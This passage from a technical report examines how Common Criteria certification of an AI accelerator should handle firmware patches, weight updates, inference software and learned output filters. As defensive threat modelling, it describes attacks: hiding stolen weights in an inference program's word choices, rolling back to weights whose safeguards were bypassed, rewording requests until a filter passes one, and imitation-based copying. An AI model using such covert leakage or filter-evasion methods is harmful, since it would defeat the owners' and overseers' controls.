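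Process certification is also weak against an attacker with access to the maker's internal systems. ENISA's *Technical Advisory on Secure Update Mechanisms* (2026), still a draft, describes how attackers broke into the build system of the software company SolarWinds and inserted malicious code, which the company then signed and sent to its customers. An accelerator would accept such an update, and its attestation would correctly report genuine firmware from the maker. An intelligence agency that wanted a leading model's weights might well try this. Evaluators who apply ALC_PAM look at the signing arrangements, but only at the time of the evaluation.

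Testing every version would not remove these risks either, since the flaws in Infineon's library and Intel's TDX Module went undetected through repeated examinations. An owner who rejects a patch until a laboratory has examined it remains exposed to a known flaw in order to avoid a possible new one. This is usually the wrong choice when the known flaw exposes weights to the host.

AI tools will probably make the problem worse. ENISA expects AI-assisted research, including tools such as Anthropic's Mythos, to increase the number of vulnerabilities that makers have to assess and patch. If makers respond with more patches, laboratories will fall further behind. If they instead put more fixes in each release, known flaws will stay unpatched longer and each release will be harder to classify as minor.

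ENISA's draft advises on delivering updates securely but explicitly leaves out whether a patch fixes the flaw. TS 9569 doesn't require independent testing of this either. The Cyber Resilience Act may help indirectly, because it requires makers to separate security updates from functional ones where feasible. Patches that contain only security repairs are smaller, easier to review and suitable for the fast-track procedures in the ISO/IEC draft.

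The best arrangement for weights is probably a time limit on unexamined updates. An owner could accept a new version at once if it came through an assessed patch procedure, but only for a fixed period, such as 90 days. In that time, a laboratory would examine the changes and sign a report containing the fingerprint of the exact firmware, much as S.A.F.E. reviewers do. If no report arrived by the deadline, the key service would stop releasing the key to servers running that version. Fritsch and Tallón propose a similar balance for certification bodies, which would trust makers' security patches by default but suspend a product's certificate if its maker failed to submit a patch for evaluation on time.

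## What changes when the model is updated

Model developers can release new weights far more often than chip makers release firmware. If a developer retrains a model every week, no laboratory could re-evaluate the accelerator for each version. Whether new weights require re-evaluation depends on how the security target classifies them. It can treat them as data that the product protects, as input to an inference program that the laboratory has evaluated, or as part of the product's own security functions.

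### Weights as data that the product protects

The X1's security target lists weights as an asset but doesn't name a model or version. Loading new weights changes the X1 no more than saving a file changes an encrypted disk, so the certificate stays valid and the maker has nothing to report to the certification body.

A new model can still require a configuration that the laboratory did not evaluate. The X1's evaluation covers one accelerator serving one confidential virtual machine. If the new model does not fit in the memory of one X1, the owner has to split it across two, and the laboratory never examined the link between them.

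The laboratory can also evaluate how the product accepts new weights, as long as a component inside the boundary checks them. On the original X1, the program that decrypts the weights runs in the confidential virtual machine, outside the boundary. The maker could bring this process into the evaluation by moving decryption into the X1's firmware and adding four controls to the security target: a signature check, a measurement, rules for the decryption key and protection against rollback.

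The developer signs each release, and the firmware refuses weights without a valid signature. This check also helps keep the weights secret. The host delivers the file, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a mistake in how an enclave reads model parameters could let an attacker run code inside it or extract its memory. An evaluator could test the check by changing one byte of the file, cutting it short, or mixing pieces of two properly signed releases. The mixing test is relevant because developers often split large models into many files, and a separate signature on each would not show that they belong together.

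An enclave's startup measurements cover its program but not the weights it loads later. To show which model is running, the firmware has to compute a fingerprint of the weights and add it to the attestation report. The evaluator would check that the firmware loads exactly the bytes it measured. If the firmware measured a file in the host's memory and then read it again to load it, the host could swap the file between the two reads.

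A separate decryption key for each release limits the damage if one key leaks. It also reduces the amount of data encrypted under each key, which matters because an encryption method is safe only up to a certain amount per key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that weights are large enough to reach such limits, especially if a developer uses one key for many models. Weekly releases of a 500-gigabyte model add up to 26 terabytes a year. For particularly risky models, they also suggest keeping the key service offline except when an enclave needs a key. With weekly releases, the service would have to come online at least once a week. The laboratory can test the X1's role in this, for instance by checking that the key never leaves the chip, but the key service remains outside the target.

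An attacker who controls the host may want to roll back to older weights, perhaps because users had found a way around that version's safeguards. The signature on the old file is still valid, as it is with old firmware. The X1 could store the lowest acceptable version number in a counter that only goes up, and an evaluator would try to reset the counter by cutting the power or reinstalling firmware. But a strict counter would also stop the developer from returning to the previous model when the new one is faulty. Many developers would probably prefer to keep a list of accepted releases in the key service, which is more flexible but moves the control outside the evaluation. Withholding a key also doesn't stop a running server that has already decrypted the old weights.

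### The inference program inside the boundary

An owner may want the laboratory to examine the inference program too, because it handles unencrypted weights. This program reads customers' requests, runs the model and returns the answers. If the target of evaluation includes the program, each new version of it is a changed product, but new weights are still only data.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect that a well-designed enclave program could serve many models and might not need frequent changes. This is easier for the code that loads the weights than for the software it depends on. They count libraries such as PyTorch, a toolkit for running models, among the components whose flaws endanger the enclave. A new architecture may also need new kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a GPU, and developers replace kernel libraries just to gain speed.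 A faster multiplication routine has no security purpose, but it reads the unencrypted weights, so at EAL4 switching to it changes the evaluators' evidence. The certification body would then have to decide whether the change was minor.

The maker can avoid some of these changes by treating the architecture as data too. The program would contain a set of general operations, and each release would include an encrypted description of how to combine them. The program would change only when a model needed a new operation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend a generic loader, but for secrecy. The enclave program is normally not encrypted, so a developer who wants to hide the architecture can't build it into the code. However, a description that controls a program is close to being a program itself, so the evaluators would have to check that no description could make the operations copy weights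 into a response.

Two of their other recommendations would also make certification easier. One is to start from an empty software image and add only the libraries the enclave needs. This gives an attacker fewer places to try and leaves fewer components whose updates would change the evaluated product. The other is to make builds reproducible, so that everyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical program. A laboratory could then confirm that the code it examined produces the fingerprint in the attestation report.

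### A model that performs a security function

Some products use a model to control access or filter output. A phone may unlock when a model recognises its owner's face, and an inference service may use a model to block responses that appear to contain secrets. The weights are then part of how the product enforces its security, so retraining them changes the evaluated function even if the code stays the same.

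Biometric certification already has rules that can be applied to this. The FIDO Alliance (2024), an industry body that promotes login without passwords, certifies biometric components and face verification. Its programme is separate from Common Criteria but uses similar ideas, including accredited laboratories and a target of evaluation that the vendor defines. For biometric components, the rules on software changes are:

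| Change after certification | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|
| Minor change that does not affect matching, such as compiling for a new platform | Justify the change in an impact analysis |
| Major change that affects matching, with the same sensor | Have a laboratory retest the product, using data from the earlier test |
| Any change combined with a new sensor | Obtain a new certification |

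The rules do not mention retraining, but a retrained matching model would most naturally count as a major change that affects matching. The laboratory can then reuse its recordings of test subjects instead of recruiting people again, but only if the vendor has never received the recordings. The FIDO Alliance gives no reason for this condition, but a vendor who had the recordings could train the new model on them, and the model would then score well without being any better at recognising other people. If a vendor gets the recordings to find out why its model made mistakes, the laboratory must therefore recruit people again to test the next version.

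Certificates for face verification in remote identity checks last three years. If the vendor makes a significant software update in that time, it sends an impact analysis to the FIDO secretariat, which decides whether the change is harmless or needs a partial or full certification. FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation* now lists a separate policy for this programme, so the details may have changed.

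These rules are workable because a laboratory can measure whether a retrained biometric product is as good as before, by counting how often the product rejects the right person or accepts a wrong or fake one. Laboratories have no equally settled test for filters on a language model's responses.

### Draft methods for evaluating machine learning

Little published work from 2025 and 2026 covers learned functions in general, and most of it is unfinished standards, proposals and conference talks. The most developed project is ISO/IEC 25959, which adapts the attack-potential table to deep learning for image recognition.

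*ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, from BSI (the British standards body, not the German certification authority), explains why the general table is not enough. Evaluators have to search for published attacks. Between 2022 and 2024, about 2,750 research papers had "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a common flaw in ordinary software. An adversarial attack changes an input so that a model misreads it, as when a sticker makes a car's software mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Another 613 titles mentioned poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data. Evaluators don't have time to review all of these papers in an evaluation meant to last a few months.

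The new table would let evaluators discard attacks that need more effort than the certificate covers. It would keep the five factors but describe them in researchers' terms, such as GPU time, the number of queries to the model, and whether the attacker knows the model's internals. For an automatic till that recognises drinks, evaluators would focus on physical patches that make an expensive item look like a cheap one. For a self-driving car, they would assume an attacker who knows the architecture, the training data and the defences.

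A score from this table could go out of date quickly. Retraining may block the attack the laboratory found and make the model vulnerable to another that the laboratory never tried, so a result for one week's model is weak evidence about the next week's. The published summaries of the project do not mention retraining.

The table is also not yet ready for use. ISO listed it as a second working draft in mid-2026. According to *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), the abstract of a talk at the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) in Rome, the editors are still developing attack scenarios, including some for language models and AI agents. Testing the scores on a model product is only a possible future project.

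A second standard, ISO/IEC 26160, would be more useful to a laboratory evaluating a learned filter. ISO describes it as AI-specific notes on the assurance requirements and the evaluators' tasks, and it may add a class of functional requirements for AI. ISO/IEC began the project only in February 2026.

The same working group is also studying whether the idea of a target of evaluation suits AI at all. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement* (2026) lists AI and cloud services among the technologies that may not fit the traditional picture of a product installed on the customer's premises. The study could lead to a new definition of "target of evaluation". In March 2026 the group extended it by six months.

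ICCC's *Strategies for CC Compliance for Systems with LLMs* (2026) describes a more basic difficulty with language models. Common Criteria assumes that the same input always produces the same output, but a language model may answer the same question differently each time. This makes the usual examination of designs and tests hard to apply. Biometric testing offers part of an answer because it measures error rates over many attempts. If a filter stops all of 10,000 randomly chosen attempts, its failure rate for such attempts is very probably below 0.03%. But an attacker doesn't choose at random, and will keep rewording a request until one version gets through.

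France may have a method before ISO does. According to ICCC's *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026), ANSSI set up a working group with French laboratories in 2025. The group has produced general approaches based on Common Criteria, with some extensions, and wants international approval for them.

### A year of updates

Suppose a service running on the X1 gets new weights every week, new inference software every month and a new driver every quarter, for a total of 68 releases a year. Assume that one of the four drivers and three of the 12 software releases contain major changes, and that the others are minor. Retraining a model that performs a security function counts as a major change here, because it may weaken that function. The driver is inside the target throughout.

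| Where the weights stand | Releases that change the certified product | Maintenance | Re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, with the inference program outside the target | 4 drivers | 3 | 1 |
| Data, with the inference program inside the target | 4 drivers, 12 software releases | 12 | 4 |
| Part of a security function, with everything inside the target | 4 drivers, 12 software releases, 52 sets of weights | 12 | 56 |

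If the driver were outside the certification boundary, each row would have four fewer events. A maker who also left out the inference program and treated the weights as data would have nothing to submit all year.

In the AMD example, a major change took about 30 weeks from the release of the patch to the new certificate. At that pace, a maker who retrained a security model every week would have about 30 re-evaluations under way at any time, and each new certificate would cover a model about 30 versions out of date.

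The table also overstates how often the maker could use maintenance, because certification bodies compare each release with the last certified version. If February's inference software contains a major change and the re-evaluation lasts until September, the releases from March to August also contain that change, so none of them counts as a minor change from the certified version. With a major release every quarter, the maker could hardly ever use maintenance.

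A small, separate filter model, retrained once a quarter, could take over the security function of blocking forbidden responses, while the main model remained data. This would reduce the year's events from 68 to 20: four for the filter, 12 for the inference software and four for the driver. However, the laboratory would have tested the filter on responses from an older main model. A new model might phrase the same forbidden content in a way the filter misses, even though the certified product had not changed.

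### Behaviour and losses through permitted outputs

The evaluation does not cover the model's general behaviour in any row of the table. If a learned filter is inside the target, the laboratory tests the maker's claims about the filter, not whether the main model gives sound medical advice. Even an X1 with perfect signature checks would load a model that someone had sabotaged during training if the developer had signed it.

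Weights can also leave through the model's answers. The security target has to allow responses out of the enclave, so a laboratory checking access to memory would have no reason to object to a response, whatever information it contained. Pattern Labs and Anthropic require the enclave program to use the weights only as inference requires. They also ask for defences against attempts to extract the weights from the deployed model, but the attacks they describe mainly concern the enclave, its software and its keys.

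A sabotaged inference program could hide weights in the wording of its answers, for example by choosing between two equally suitable words to send one bit. A 500-gigabyte model contains 4 trillion bits. If each token carried one bit, a service producing 1,000 tokens a second would take about 127 years to leak the whole model. A large service producing a million tokens a second would take 46 days, if the thief could collect all the responses. Evaluating the inference program makes such a hidden function harder to plant. The limits on outgoing data that RAND asks for at SL4 would slow the leak, and a laboratory could test whether they worked.

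Imitation is harder to prevent because the attacker doesn't have to break anything. A competitor can send a model many questions, record the answers and train another model to give similar ones. The copy has different weights and may perform less well, but it could still be good enough for the competitor. A limit on questions strict enough to stop this would probably make the service useless to ordinary customers. The developer can watch for suspicious accounts and close them, but an evaluation of the accelerator wouldn't cover this because it is part of running the service. If the X1's maker listed imitation as a threat anyway, the laboratory would have to decide how good a copy must be to count as theft, and Common Criteria has no rule for that.

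### Whether to leave the model outside

Leaving the model outside the boundary makes certification practical for a product whose weights change every week. It reduces the year's 68 events to 16, or to four if the inference program is also outside. Laboratories can also use methods they already know. One objection is that the certificate then omits what most users care about, such as whether the model can be trusted and how easily someone can manipulate it. A customer who hears that an AI service runs on certified hardware could easily assume someone has checked the model too.

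This complaint matters less to an owner who fears theft. Treating weights as data addresses that fear directly, and bringing the model into the target would add 52 re-evaluations a year without making the weights much harder to steal. A hospital that uses the model to help with diagnoses has more reason to complain, because a certificate for the enclave is not evidence that the diagnoses are right.

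ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026) proposes a compromise. Evaluators would use traditional penetration testing against the AI-specific assets listed in prEN 18282, a draft European cybersecurity standard, instead of attacking the model itself. This suits laboratories, whose staff know how to break into software, and it could cover much of what an owner of weights needs. But a system whose model can be manipulated by a cleverly worded request could presumably still pass, so the hospital would gain less from it.

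It would be better to evaluate the accelerator and a small weight loader under Common Criteria, and to test the model's behaviour separately each time the weights change. The fingerprint of the weights could link the two evaluations, as firmware fingerprints do in S.A.F.E. reports. The key service would release the key only for certified hardware and for weights with a current test report. A model updated weekly would need a new behaviour test every week, but the laboratory would not have to re-evaluate the chip.
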